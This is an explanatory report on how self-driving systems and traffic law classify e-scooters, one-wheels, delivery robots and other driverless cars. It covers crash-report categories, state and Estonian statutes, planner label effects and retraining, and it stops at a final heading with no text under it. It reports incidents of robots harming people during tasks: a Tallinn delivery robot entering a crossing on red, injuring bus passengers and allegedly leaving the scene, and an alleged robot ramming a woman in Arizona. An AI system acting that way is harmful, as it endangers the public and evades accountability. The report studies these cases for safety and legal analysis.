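When Waymo reported the crash with a San Francisco rider who emerged from behind a building in December 2024, it chose "Non-Motorist: Other" instead of following the literal definitions. Only the written narrative in the report NHTSA published identifies the person as a "scooterist". Waymo's choice was sensible, since few readers would look for an e-scooter among the motorcycles. But a company that followed the definitions would have filed the same crash differently, so a total for either category could combine reports filed under both practices. NHTSA has published other Waymo reports with the same entry, and readers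 can't tell from that field alone whether the device was an e-scooter, a one-wheel or a wheelchair.

NHTSA has since revised the form, but the options seem to have changed little. The change log in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) shows that a 2023 amendment added fields for software versions, permits and federal exemptions but did not change the 16 options. NHTSA changed the data fields again in June 2025. According to NHTSA, Avride filed a crash under "Non-Motorist: Cyclist" in May 2026, so at least that option remained.

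For now, crash narratives make up for much of the information lost when a device has no category of its own, provided the company mentions the device. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes in which the automated system was engaged, few enough for one person to read every narrative.

Police records have a similar gap. NHTSA's model for state crash reports puts wheelchair users, skaters, people on personal conveyances and people inside a building under one person type, "Other Pedestrian". A one-wheel rider hit at a junction would be recorded under the same type as someone hit inside a building.

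### Rules in 176 places

Between autumn 2017 and spring 2018, Fang and colleagues searched the traffic rules of 55 US states and territories, 101 cities and 20 university campuses. They counted how many had a rule for each kind of device:

| Device | States and territories (of 55) | Cities (of 101) | Campuses (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway-type devices | 38 | 13 | 7 |
| Motorized kick scooters | 16 | 38 | 12 |
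| Motorized skateboards | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Hoverboards | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Electric unicycles, including one-wheels | 0 | 0 | 1 |

How common a device was doesn't explain these numbers. Segways were never numerous, but their manufacturer lobbied for them and won laws in 33 states within a year of launch. Campuses wrote hoverboard rules mainly because the batteries caught fire, and about half of those campuses banned the boards outright. Neither the lobbying nor the fires had much to do with how the devices behave in traffic.

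A one-wheel rider in a state without a specific rule still had a legal class. Most states define a "vehicle" as nearly any device that can carry a person on a road, and Fang and colleagues concluded that motorized devices with no rule of their own could count as vehicles in 51 of the 55 states and territories. Segway laws didn't cover one-wheels, which also balance themselves, because every state that defined the Segway required two wheels side by side. A hoverboard appears to meet that requirement, so in a state whose Segway law allowed riding on sidewalks, a hoverboard rider could claim that right but a one-wheel rider couldn't.

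California legislators avoided the problem of counting wheels. The state had banned motorized skateboards in 1977, after complaints about the noise and fumes of petrol models. When it legalised electric ones in 2015, it created the "electrically motorized board", now section 313.5 of the Vehicle Code. The definition covers any wheeled device that carries one person standing on a floorboard of at most 60 by 18 inches, with an electric motor averaging under 1,000 watts and a top speed under power of no more than 20 miles per hour. The Onewheel XR fits this definition, though it doesn't mention one-wheels.

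The speed limit in the definition excluded many of the devices it was written for. Of the six electric skateboards whose specifications Fang and colleagues list, four could go faster than 20 miles per hour. The separate category also meant that California had different rules for similar machines. E-scooter riders needed a driving licence and had to stay off the sidewalk, but neither rule applied to electric skateboard riders.

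### What a catch-all class loses and keeps

Fang and colleagues think states should stop writing separate rules for each device. They propose a single class for any human-powered or motorized device that carries one unenclosed person and measures at most 24 by 42 inches. Riders would mostly follow bicycle rules on the road and yield to pedestrians everywhere. New devices would have rules from the day they appeared, and riders and police would have only one set to learn. Larger one-person devices would count as bicycles by default, so that manufacturers couldn't escape regulation by making a device slightly bigger.

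This is a good argument for a broad class in law, where the rules can be the same for a hoverboard and a one-wheel. It is weaker for a driving system, which has to predict where each will be in three seconds. Suppose a class contains 60 hoverboard riders travelling at 8 miles per hour and 40 electric skateboarders at 22. The average is 13.6, but nobody in the class is moving at that speed. After three seconds, a forecast based on the average would put a hoverboard rider 7.5 metres too far along and a skateboarder 11 metres short. An average body size would be similarly misleading for a class like Argoverse's "wheeled device", which covers both skateboards and golf carts.

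An engineer can avoid much of this error by giving the class its full spread of speeds instead of only the average. In the example, that means an expected speed of 6.1 metres per second, give or take 3.1. Suppose a car meets a one-wheel doing 8.5 metres per second and gets its first speed measurement after a tenth of a second, with a position error of 10 centimetres. Because the expected range is so wide, a tracking filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.83 and estimates 8.1 metres per second. A filter tuned for walking pace, like the one that lags behind a mislabelled scooter, would estimate 2.2 metres per second, so a vague class can be much safer for the rider of a rare device than a precise but wrong one.

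The counting problem has no similar fix. If crashes involving one-wheels rose from 5 a year to 15 while those involving e-scooters fell from 100 to 90, a class containing both would show 105 in each year. The people who decide which devices get their own class would have no sign that one-wheels were becoming common. Regulators were able to link four deaths to the Onewheel because the reports named the product.

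A catch-all class lets annotators record a rider without mislabelling them or leaving them out. The crash-report entry "Non-Motorist: Other" at least records that the car hit a person, which "Other, see Narrative" on the same form does not. The benefit depends on how the class is then handled. Uber's software treated its "other" objects as stationary, and the nuScenes benchmark ignores "personal mobility" riders.

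A catch-all class also makes it easier to separate out a device later, as long as the original material survives. Someone looking for one-wheels in nuScenes could start with the 395 personal mobility boxes. If the annotators had labeled those riders as adult pedestrians, the search would cover more than 208,000 boxes. An injury code comes without an image, so nobody can tell from a 2019 entry for "other pedestrian conveyance" what the patient was riding.

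## Delivery robots and driverless cars as road users

E-scooters and one-wheels carry a person, so a car that misclassifies the rider has usually still detected someone to avoid. A delivery robot carries no one, and the seven driving datasets that differ in how they classify e-scooter riders have no class for delivery robots.

### A right turn in West Hollywood

On the night of 27 December 2024, a Waymo car with no passenger hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot that was crossing a street in West Hollywood, a small city next to Los Angeles. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the collision. The robot reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct its line, and was starting towards the ramp when the car turned right into it. The two machines stayed locked together for about a minute and left undamaged. The person who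 posted the video said that the robot had crossed on red, but this isn't clear from the footage.

Waymo gave a different account of the collision. It said the robot had paused at the kerb and then driven into the turning lane just as the car entered the intersection, and that the car braked hard and was doing 4 miles per hour when it made contact. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles* follows Waymo's version. In the video, the robot instead seems to be finishing a crossing, and that difference would matter to a court.

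When TechCrunch asked Waymo whether the car had seen the robot, a spokesperson said the system had correctly identified it as an inanimate object. The company added that its software distinguishes between kinds of road users and objects and adjusts the car's behavior accordingly, for example by being more cautious around children and pedestrians.

"Inanimate object" may be the name of a class in Waymo's software or only the spokesperson's description. Either way, the term describes the robot by what it isn't, like the catch-all classes that hold one-wheels. It covers both a wardrobe lying in the road and a moving tram, so it doesn't indicate whether the object can start moving by itself, where it is likely to go, or whether it will give way.

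They also don't settle who is in charge of the robot. Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling it at the time, which was still the company's practice at intersections. A person was deciding when the robot moved, as a driver does in a car, but that person wasn't there to make eye contact with drivers or wave them through.

The car was moving at 4 miles per hour when it hit the robot, and it had nearly stopped in time. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 27 centimetres to stop from that speed. If the car had approached at 6 metres per second (13 miles per hour), it would have had to start braking less than a twentieth of a second sooner. The approach speed and braking rate are assumptions, and the calculation treats the robot as stationary. With so small a margin, a slightly more cautious approach to the corner could have prevented the contact, and the class of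 an object is one of the things that can make a car approach more cautiously.

### The same box as an obstacle, a pedestrian or a vehicle

A simplified planner shows how much can depend on the label. It isn't Waymo's, and its numbers are only plausible. The car is turning right at 6 metres per second. A box about 60 centimetres wide has stopped at the foot of a kerb ramp, one metre outside the strip of road the car will sweep through.

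If the system labels a delivery robot an "obstacle", the planner predicts that the robot will stay where it is. The car therefore keeps its speed when passing it with a metre of room, as it would with a bin.

If the label is "pedestrian", the planner has to allow for the person stepping into the road, because people standing at crossings often do. It slows the car to 3 metres per second and stops if the person seems about to cross.

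The label "vehicle" leads to different predictions. Vehicles mostly follow lanes, and one stopped at the kerb is probably parked, or about to give way and then pull out in the direction of traffic. The planner leaves a wider gap and slows to 5 metres per second, but the forecast doesn't include a short sideways dash to a ramp.

Now the box rolls into the strip when the car is 3 metres away. The car takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its speed at contact, *u*, follows from its approach speed *v*:

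u² = v² − 2 × 6 × (3 − 0.2v)

| Label | Predicted movement | Approach speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | none | 6 | contact at 3.8 m/s (8.5 mph) |
| Vehicle | along the lane, after giving way | 5 | contact at 1.0 m/s (2.2 mph) |
| Pedestrian | may step out | 3 | stops with 1.65 m to spare |

The example makes the obstacle label look more dangerous than it needs to be, because the car gets no warning until the robot is in its way. A robot rolling at 1.5 metres per second takes about two thirds of a second to cover the metre between the ramp and the strip. The car, travelling at 6 metres per second, covers 4 metres in that time, so it was 7 metres away when the robot began to move. It can stop in 4.2 metres. A planner that keeps checking whether obstacles have started to move could therefore avoid the collision without changing the label. The danger comes from assuming that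 an obstacle will stay put, as Uber's software did for everything in its "other" class.

Waymo's car braked hard, so it did respond to the robot's movement. Waymo didn't tell TechCrunch what path the software had predicted for the robot beforehand, or whether the car had already slowed for it. The phrase "inanimate object" could fit any row of the table.

There is a fair argument for treating a robot with less care than a person, because hitting a child is far worse than damaging a machine. A car that crawled past every bin would also hold up traffic, and hard braking can injure people. But the label in the example tells the planner both how the thing may move and how bad it would be to hit it. A delivery robot at a crossing moves much like a pedestrian, though hitting it does about as much harm as hitting a suitcase, so any one of the three labels gets at least one of those wrong. An engineer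 can avoid the problem by storing the two properties separately, which takes little work once somebody has noticed the need, though that need rarely arose with pedestrians, bins and cars.

### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light at the corner of Luise and Tehnika streets. A city bus with standing passengers braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine people on the bus were hurt. According to Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the robot belonged to Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, and Starship Technologies developed it. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, also names Starship, as the operator, in its entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

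Loštšin (2026) reported for the public broadcaster ERR, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, that the robot had caused the accident and left before the police arrived. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) summarises the fuller account that the bus company, Tallinn Transport, gave ERR. According to the company, the robot came from Tehnika Street, the driver and other road users noticed it approaching, the driver braked, and standing passengers fell. The company said that a participant in a traffic accident who leaves the scene without meeting their legal obligations may be committing an offence. Andrei Novikov, a board member, told ERR's Russian-language channel that the robot had driven away and that the police would have to establish why.

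Starship accepted that its robot had misread the signal. Its chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed the dark, an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic lights, and two sets of signals that lined up from the robot's position. He also said that a light sensor hadn't worked properly and that the company would fix it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). Reports disagree about which signals lined up. According to The Machine Record, they were the pedestrian and vehicle lights, which would explain the mistake more simply, because the robot could have mistaken a green vehicle light for its own.

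Aaviksoo denied that the robot had fled, saying that it stayed for about ten minutes and contacted the support team, who moved it off the road. The Machine Record adds that Starship based its denial on the robot's telemetry (the data it sends back as it drives), which showed it waiting for several minutes at a safe spot beside the road. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, says that the robot reportedly carried on with its delivery. Much of this is compatible, since the robot could have waited ten minutes and still left before the police arrived. The bus footage Kaper describes shows the impact pushing the robot across the roadway, but it can't show what a support worker was doing or why.

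While it investigated, Starship kept its robots away from the junction. The precaution was sensible but narrow, because other junctions also have bright advertisements and signals in a row.

A similar collision had happened in Tallinn in April 2020, when a robot ran into the right wheel of a turning bus in the Mustamäe district. Nobody was hurt. Dangers to the robot and to people near it are easy to foresee, but in October 2026 people inside the larger vehicle were injured because its driver tried to avoid the robot.

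### What it costs to brake for a robot

A person standing on a bus without holding on tips over when the bus slows too fast for their feet to keep up. If their centre of mass is about a metre above the floor and their toes are 15 centimetres in front of it, the limit is roughly

9.8 × 0.15 / 1 ≈ 1.5 metres per second squared

A bus travelling at 30 kilometres per hour needs 23 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, and 7 metres in an emergency, at 5 metres per second squared. If a delivery robot rolls out 15 metres ahead, the driver can brake gently and hit it at about 18 kilometres per hour, or brake hard enough to miss it and throw anyone who isn't holding on. These figures are illustrative, and passengers with a firm grip on a pole can withstand much harder braking.

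A driver who knew for certain that the thing ahead was a box of groceries should probably choose gentle braking. Few drivers could be certain at six on a late October evening, when a low shape on a crossing might be a child or somebody in a wheelchair. Let *p* be the chance that it is a person, *H* the harm of hitting a person, and *F* the harm of the falls that hard braking causes. If the damage to a robot is small enough to ignore, hard braking is right when

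p × H > F

If hitting a person is 50 times as bad as the falls, the driver should brake hard whenever there is more than a 2% chance that a person is in the way. The bus driver in Tallinn had a fraction of a second and no way to get that chance below 2%, so braking hard was reasonable even if it caused the falls.

An automated bus would have to make the same trade-off, on terms its engineers had set in advance. If it could identify a delivery robot with 99.9% certainty, it could protect its passengers by braking gently and accepting a bump. The label "inanimate object", which may have let a car approach a West Hollywood corner too fast, could have kept people from falling in Tallinn. But the softmax scores of a closed-set classifier aren't reliable enough to justify that much certainty, particularly for a machine that isn't among its categories.

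### American states call it a pedestrian, more or less

Virginia was the first US state to pass a law for delivery robots, which its governor signed in February 2017. Starship had helped the sponsors draft it. The law covered electric devices that weighed less than 50 pounds without cargo and went no faster than 10 miles per hour. They could use sidewalks and crosswalks without a person nearby if somebody monitored them remotely and could take over. Towns and cities could set stricter rules or ban them. Idaho, Wisconsin, Florida and Ohio passed similar laws the same year, and "personal delivery device" became the usual American name for the category.

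The laws had to settle how drivers must treat such a device at a crossing. Florida gave a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk all the rights and duties of a pedestrian in the same circumstances, so drivers must treat it as they would a person on foot. But the robot must yield to actual pedestrians and may not unreasonably get in their way. It must also obey signals, carry a plate with a number and the operator's contact details, and have insurance.

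Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 counts delivery robots as pedestrians and covers much bigger machines than Virginia's original law did. A robot may weigh up to 550 pounds unloaded and travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and 25 on roads.

Classifying delivery robots as pedestrians has practical advantages. Drivers already know to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. They don't have to identify the robot first, which matters at night, and legislatures don't have to rewrite the rules for turning cars. The drawback is that rules written to protect people from injury now also protect robots, and passengers can be hurt when a bus brakes for one.

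The word is also a poor guide to motion. If a car's software predicted walking pace (1.4 metres per second, or 4.2 metres in three seconds) for anything that the law calls a pedestrian, the error for a robot at its legal limit would be:

| Rule | Speed limit for the robot | Distance in 3 seconds (m) | Error at walking pace (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2017 | 6 km/h | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Virginia, 2017 | 10 mph | 13.4 | 9.2 |
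| Pennsylvania, pedestrian areas | 12 mph | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| Pennsylvania, roads | 25 mph | 33.5 | 29.3 |

Many robots travel well below these limits, so the table shows the worst case the law permits. Weight widens the gap. A 75-kilogram adult at walking pace has about 74 joules of kinetic energy. Pennsylvania law also classes delivery robots as pedestrians, but an empty one at the maximum weight, doing 12 miles per hour on a footpath, has about 3,600 joules, nearly 50 times as much.

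### Estonia gave it a name

Estonia passed its law on delivery robots a few months after Virginia and created a new category for them. According to NJORD Law's *The Estonian start-up Starship Technologies delivery bots were given a green light*, a committee of the Riigikogu, the national parliament, introduced the bill on 8 March 2017, and parliament passed it on 14 June by 86 votes to none. The law firm regarded it as the first Estonian law on vehicles that have no driver in the traditional sense. Estonia's rules for e-scooters, which it classes as "personal light electric vehicles", took effect only in January 2021, so robots had a legal class there before scooters did.

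Riigikogu's *Road Traffic Act* (2010), in the version in force at the end of 2025, defines a "self-driving delivery robot" as a partly or fully automated, or remotely controlled, vehicle that runs on wheels or another chassis, senses its surroundings, and can use that information to move without a driver's control. The robot is a vehicle but not a motor vehicle, because the definition of a motor vehicle expressly excludes it. It is also not a pedestrian, a term the Act reserves for people, including those on roller skates, muscle-powered kick scooters and kicksleds.

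Lawmakers then had to fit the new term into the existing definitions. Under the Act, pavements and footpaths are for pedestrians, delivery robots and personal light electric vehicles. Robots may also use shared cycle and pedestrian tracks, but not cycle lanes or cycle tracks.

Deciding who is responsible for a machine that drives itself was harder. The Act relies on two concepts, the "user" and "controlling". The user is the person or company that directly possesses the robot and uses it in traffic. Someone who only receives a service from it, without substantive control over its maintenance or operation, isn't a user. Going by The Machine Record's account, the user in the Tallinn case would seem to be Starship rather than Bolt, though their contract might change that.

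Under the Act, controlling a delivery robot covers steering it by hand or by remote control. It also covers setting its route and its instructions for moving and stopping in advance, but only "to the extent that the self-driving delivery robot follows such instructions". That limit seems hard to apply to what happened in Tallinn. If Starship had instructed the robot to wait at red lights, and it crossed because it mistook red for green, then arguably nobody was controlling it. Starship could reply that the robot was following its instructions and had only misread the light. Either way the robot still has a user, which is presumably why the Act defines one.

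The duties that NJORD Law lists fall on that user. The robot may not exceed 6 kilometres per hour. It must carry an identification number and the user's name and telephone number, and the user must have liability insurance. The user must be a resident of Estonia, at least 18 years old, skilled in operating the robot, and sober. After an accident the possessor is liable like the driver of a car, and somebody has to establish whether the driver was drunk. This last rule shows that the drafters copied a motorist's obligations and applied them to a person at a desk.

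Cars face stricter rules. A handful of taxis in Tallinn run under remote control, and IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the law treats the remote operator as the driver, fully responsible for the vehicle. Fully autonomous cars remain prohibited, and regulators require a safety driver in each remotely operated taxi. Police blamed the operator for the first crash, and Bliq, the taxi company, also called it human error. The operator had stopped at a red light and then continued through the intersection, where a vehicle in the bus lane, its view blocked by other traffic, hit the taxi. The same traffic code therefore allows a machine the size of a grocery box to cross a road autonomously but does not allow a car to do so. This distinction makes sense if harm depends mainly on the machine's weight, but the October collision is a counterexample.

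### Whose fault under another class

California had left delivery robots largely to its cities when the two machines met in West Hollywood, so state law had no settled category for them. The state's Vehicle Code defines a pedestrian as a person, which excludes the robot. It defines a vehicle as a device that can move people or property on a highway, with exceptions for devices that are human-powered or run on rails. Read literally, that definition covers a delivery robot, though its drafters probably did not have one in mind.

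The robot's class would probably have affected how blame was divided. A driver turning right must yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. If the robot had a pedestrian's rights, a lawyer for Serve could argue from the video that it was still completing its crossing and that the car had to wait. Waymo could answer that a pedestrian may not suddenly leave the kerb into the path of a car that is too close to stop. As a vehicle, the robot would be in a weaker position, because a California driver may not start from a standstill or back up until it is reasonably safe, and the robot seems to have done both. If the robot crossed on red, it would be at fault in either class. Nothing was damaged, and neither company told TechCrunch how they would divide liability in a worse collision.

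A robot that enters the crossing on a red light in Tallinn is in the wrong whether the law calls it a pedestrian, a vehicle or a robot. The Estonian Act says that a road user who must give way may not move if this might force others to change speed abruptly, and entering on red is a clear example. The robot's legal class matters afterwards, when nine passengers want to know whom to claim from.

| If the robot counts as | West Hollywood | Tallinn |
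|---|---|---|
| A loose object | The driver should avoid it if possible; whoever left it in the road may be liable | A claim against the owner for leaving an object in the way |
| A pedestrian | The turning car must yield, unless the robot left the kerb suddenly or crossed on red | The robot is in the wrong, but pedestrians as such need no insurance and no number |
| A vehicle | The robot must wait until it can move safely | The robot is in the wrong, and the search is on for its driver |
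| A delivery robot, under Estonian rules | The possessor answers as a driver would | The possessor is in the wrong, insured, and named on the robot |

Classing delivery robots simply as pedestrians would serve the passengers worst, which may be why Florida also requires plates and insurance for robots with pedestrian rights. Estonia's rules serve the passengers best. They also provide a legal basis for the dispute about fleeing, because a robot's user has a driver's obligations and can therefore leave the scene of an accident through the robot, whereas a mere object can't leave the scene. The remaining questions are what the user had to do before moving the robot and whether waiting ten minutes was enough.

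Starship might be able to pass some of the blame to the owner of the advertisement. Estonian law bars signs in a road's protection zone if they mislead road users or make a traffic signal hard to distinguish, and the owner of a sign that breaks the rules must compensate road users for the damage. The Act defines a road user as a person, either a pedestrian or a driver, so Starship would have to claim as the robot's driver. It would also have to show that the rule protects drivers that rely on cameras. A machine can mistake a board for a traffic light even if no human would, and whoever put up the board had no reason to test for that.

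### Broken bus shelters

San Francisco limited sidewalk robots to a small number of permits in 2017, after one of its supervisors had proposed banning them, and Toronto barred them in 2021. The objections were mostly about crowded sidewalks and the people who depend on them, such as wheelchair users and blind people, and had little to do with cars.

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago after reportedly failing to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics*. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) groups the Chicago collisions with one in Valence and records no injuries. Some Chicago residents had been petitioning the city since late 2025 to suspend its trial of the robots. Lidar has a known difficulty detecting glass because its pulses mostly pass through it, whereas human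 pedestrians almost never walk into bus shelters.

A statute can give delivery robots the rights of pedestrians, but pedestrians also have duties that traffic codes leave out because people already know them. In September 2022 a Serve robot rolled through a crime scene that police had taped off in Los Angeles. In Arizona, a 73-year-old woman is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. A person who did what she alleges would face arrest. To enforce these duties when a robot is involved, a court needs a company to hold responsible, so the plate with the operator's name matters more in these cases than the robot's legal status as a pedestrian.

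Virginia's law let towns decide whether to allow delivery robots. This suits residents who object to them but makes things harder for operators, since a robot that is legal on one side of a municipal boundary may be banned on the other. Engineers of self-driving cars also can't assume that their cars will meet no robots where none have a permit, just as Britain's ban hasn't kept e-scooters off the road.

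### When the other car has no driver either

A driverless car looks like a car, so a detector can recognise it easily. A Waymo vehicle that comes up behind another one will draw a box around it and correctly label it "vehicle", but some of the assumptions about behaviour that go with that label may be out of date.

In the summer of 2024, people living beside a San Francisco car park where Waymo kept idle cars complained of honking in the early hours. A neighbour livestreamed the cars honking at each new arrival as it manoeuvred for a space. Waymo explained that, to avoid low-speed collisions, it had recently programmed its cars to honk if another car came too close while reversing towards them. The company said this worked well in the city but that it hadn't quite anticipated how often it would happen in its own car parks, and it changed the software.

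Each Waymo had followed its rule of honking at a reversing car. The rule works well on a street, where the driver of the reversing car is usually a person who hasn't looked, and a horn makes people look. In the car park, the reversing car was another Waymo. The number of chances to honk also rises much faster than the number of cars, because in principle any pair can set off a horn when one of the two reverses. Two cars make one pair, and 20 make 190. A test on public roads, where a Waymo seldom met another reversing Waymo, could have gone perfectly without revealing the problem.

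Unusually, the company caused this distribution shift itself by adding its own cars to the traffic, which gave annotators no new type of object to label. The change in traffic from e-scooters came from rental companies putting them on the street.

Meetings between identical cars also raise the older problem of who goes first. Human drivers settle it with a nod or by creeping forward. In 2009, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely while they kept inching forward. Two cars that cautious could wait for each other indefinitely, and if both used the same fixed timer, they might repeatedly set off and stop at the same time.

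Two driverless cars can block each other if they keep stopping and starting at the same time. Computer networks solve the equivalent problem by making each machine wait a random time before trying again. If each car picks one of four delays at random, the chance that both pick the same one is 1 in 4, and the chance of three ties in a row is 1 in 64. Right-of-way rules settle many cases without random delays, and cars from one company could exchange messages. Cars from competing companies would need to agree on a method first.

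Identical behavior can cause problems across a whole fleet, not just between two vehicles. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each dead signal as a four-way stop, and they got through thousands of them. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what they saw, and so many did this at once that the replies came late. Cars waited at intersections and added to the jams. Human drivers would have made some bad decisions too, but few would have made the same one at the same moment.

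People driving near these vehicles have to adjust their expectations too. An autonomous bus in Gothenburg braked near the Kapellplatsen stop on its first day carrying passengers, in May 2026, and a tram ran into the back of it, according to the OECD's *Self-Driving Bus Collides with Tram on First Passenger Day in Gothenburg* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The bus may have had a good reason to brake, and the tram driver may have followed too closely. But drivers learn when to expect a bus to stop by following buses driven by people, and an automated one may stop at other times.

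Driverless cars have posed a legal problem even though they are clearly cars. In California, traffic tickets go to a driver, so police who stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in 2025 had nobody to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead, without changing the car's class.

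## Adding a class to a system already on the road

A legislature can add a category to the traffic code by passing an act, but a company that runs driverless cars first has to notice that the category is missing, which the usual test scores are bad at showing. It then has to collect examples of the new machine, retrain a network, adjust the software that uses the network's output and test the result, all while its cars keep driving.

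### A quarter of a point

Suppose that 1 in 100 vulnerable road users in a city rides an e-scooter, and that a detector finds 70% of the scooter riders and 95% of everyone else. Its overall recall is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 70% = 94.75%

The scooters have cost a quarter of a percentage point, which an engineer could easily put down to bad weather or a batch of difficult images. The average still looks respectable when scooter riders make up a large share of the people the detector misses:

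| Scooter riders among vulnerable road users | Overall recall | Scooter riders among the people missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.98% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 94.75% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 93.75% | 24% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 40% |

A team would need about 30,000 labelled people for a drop in detection from 95% to 94.75% to equal twice the standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. With scooter riders scored separately, 20 riders would be enough if the detector missed six of them, because a detector that finds 95% of riders would miss six or more out of 20 only about 3 times in 10,000.

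To score scooter riders separately, someone has to label them in the test images, which requires already knowing to look for them. If the test images are older than the scooters, the score won't change, however many scooters are on the streets.

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch, who use the e-scooter as their example of an unforeseen road user, warn that a model's average score can hide poor results on difficult cases when there are many easy ones. They recommend also scoring the model on slices, subsets of the data that engineers pick out because they matter for safety. They add that risk depends on severity as well as frequency, so a rare event can matter as much as a common one.

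The whole procedure assumes that the world a model meets in use is the one that supplied its training and test data, and the e-scooter breaks that assumption. Abrecht and colleagues divide such distribution shifts into changes in the world, such as new technology, fashion or the seasons, and mismatches that developers introduce themselves, for instance by training on simulated images or images from a different camera. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) distinguishes familiar objects under new conditions from entirely new kinds of object, and also uses the electric scooter as its example of a new kind. A company can prepare for snow by recording in it, but it can't record a machine that nobody has built yet.

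Some warning signs don't depend on the class list. A fleet could save every track in which a "pedestrian" moves faster than 5 metres per second. This would catch fast scooter riders and a few sprinters, but it would miss the average rider in the Indianapolis study, who travelled at 3.8 metres per second.

Near misses are another sign that a system may lack a class. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission paper that tested indicators of crash risk on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time. If near misses with "pedestrians" rose in one district, an engineer would have a reason to watch the video and would see that the "pedestrians"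 were on scooters.

Someone still has to choose which video to watch. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this choice as a problem in its own right, because monitoring produces far more data than developers can examine.

### Old class, catch-all or new class

A team that knows about a new kind of road user may still decide not to give it a class. Abrecht and colleagues offer a useful test, using the example of a road sign that a network has never seen. If the sign means "stop" and the network mistakes it for another sign that also means "stop", the car stops and the mistake does no harm.

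An existing class is good enough if the car behaves correctly despite the wrong label. The label "pedestrian" works for a scooter rider at a signalled crossing, but not for one the car is overtaking in Wisconsin or one about to pull away from the kerb. The team therefore has to check each manoeuvre separately.

With a catch-all class, the system still detects the rider but doesn't record how common each type of device has become. A separate class for a device is worth adding if a later module would treat that device differently, and that module then needs changing too. For example, feeding a new e-scooter class into the old pedestrian filter would improve the statistics without changing how the vehicle drives.

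The number of examples also limits the choice. MicroVision's detectors learned from a dataset with 5,091 labelled e-scooter riders. A company that labels 2,000 randomly chosen vulnerable road users a day would collect 5,000 e-scooter riders in about eight months if 1 in 100 were on an e-scooter. For a group that made up only 1 in 1,000, as one-wheel riders perhaps do in many cities, it would take nearly seven years. A targeted search is much faster, but the team has to know what to search for.

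It takes less work to keep the rider in the pedestrian class and add an attribute such as "on a powered device". The rules for giving way still work, and only the motion-prediction software has to read the attribute. This seems the best first step for e-scooters.

### What old data teaches

The company now has new images with an e-scooter class and an archive of older ones without it. If annotators left scooter riders in the archive unlabelled, those riders count as background and pull the network's confidence towards the share of riders with labels, as in the example of merging two datasets. With 6,000 labelled riders in the new images and 2,000 unlabelled ones in the archive, that share is 0.75. If annotators instead labelled the archive's riders as pedestrians, the network learns that three quarters of people who look like this are e-scooter riders and the rest are pedestrians.

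Annotators can relabel the archive by hand, which is slow. A shortcut is to train a first model on the new images only, run it over the archive, and have annotators check whatever it finds. They won't see the riders it misses, which are probably the small and half-hidden ones. Engineers can also tell the training software to skip the penalty wherever the first model detects a possible unlabelled rider. The network then learns nothing from that patch, which is better than wrongly learning that no rider is there.

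Leaving the archive out altogether would be worse, because a network trained only on new examples can lose what it learned from the old ones. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a toy network with a single weight shows how it happens. Suppose the network's raw score *s* for "cyclist" is a weight *w* times the amount of wheel in the image, which is 1 for a cyclist and 0.6 for a scooter rider. With *w* = 3, the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) gives a confidence of 0.95 for the cyclist and 0.86 for the scooter rider. An engineer then trains the network only on scooter riders, labelled "not a cyclist". Training can lower the wrong 0.86 only by reducing *w*. When *w* reaches 0.5, the confidence has fallen to 0.57 for scooter riders, but also to 0.62 for cyclists, although the new training included no pictures of cyclists.

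A real network has millions of weights and can learn to tell cyclists from e-scooter riders by the pedals and the saddle, as long as its training still includes cyclists. So the usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for recognising the old classes.

Both remedies change a network that the company has already tested. Marko and colleagues point out that fixing an error or adding a function can have side effects on functions that engineers had already proven, so some form of renewed certification is needed, which costs money. The company also has to work out which versions of its vehicles need the change and test each of them, some only in simulation. In the meantime, Marko and colleagues want a vehicle to stop using an unsafe function or use it only where it can do no harm. For scooters, that might mean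 keeping driverless cars off a few streets or slowing them down there.

### Freezing the old network

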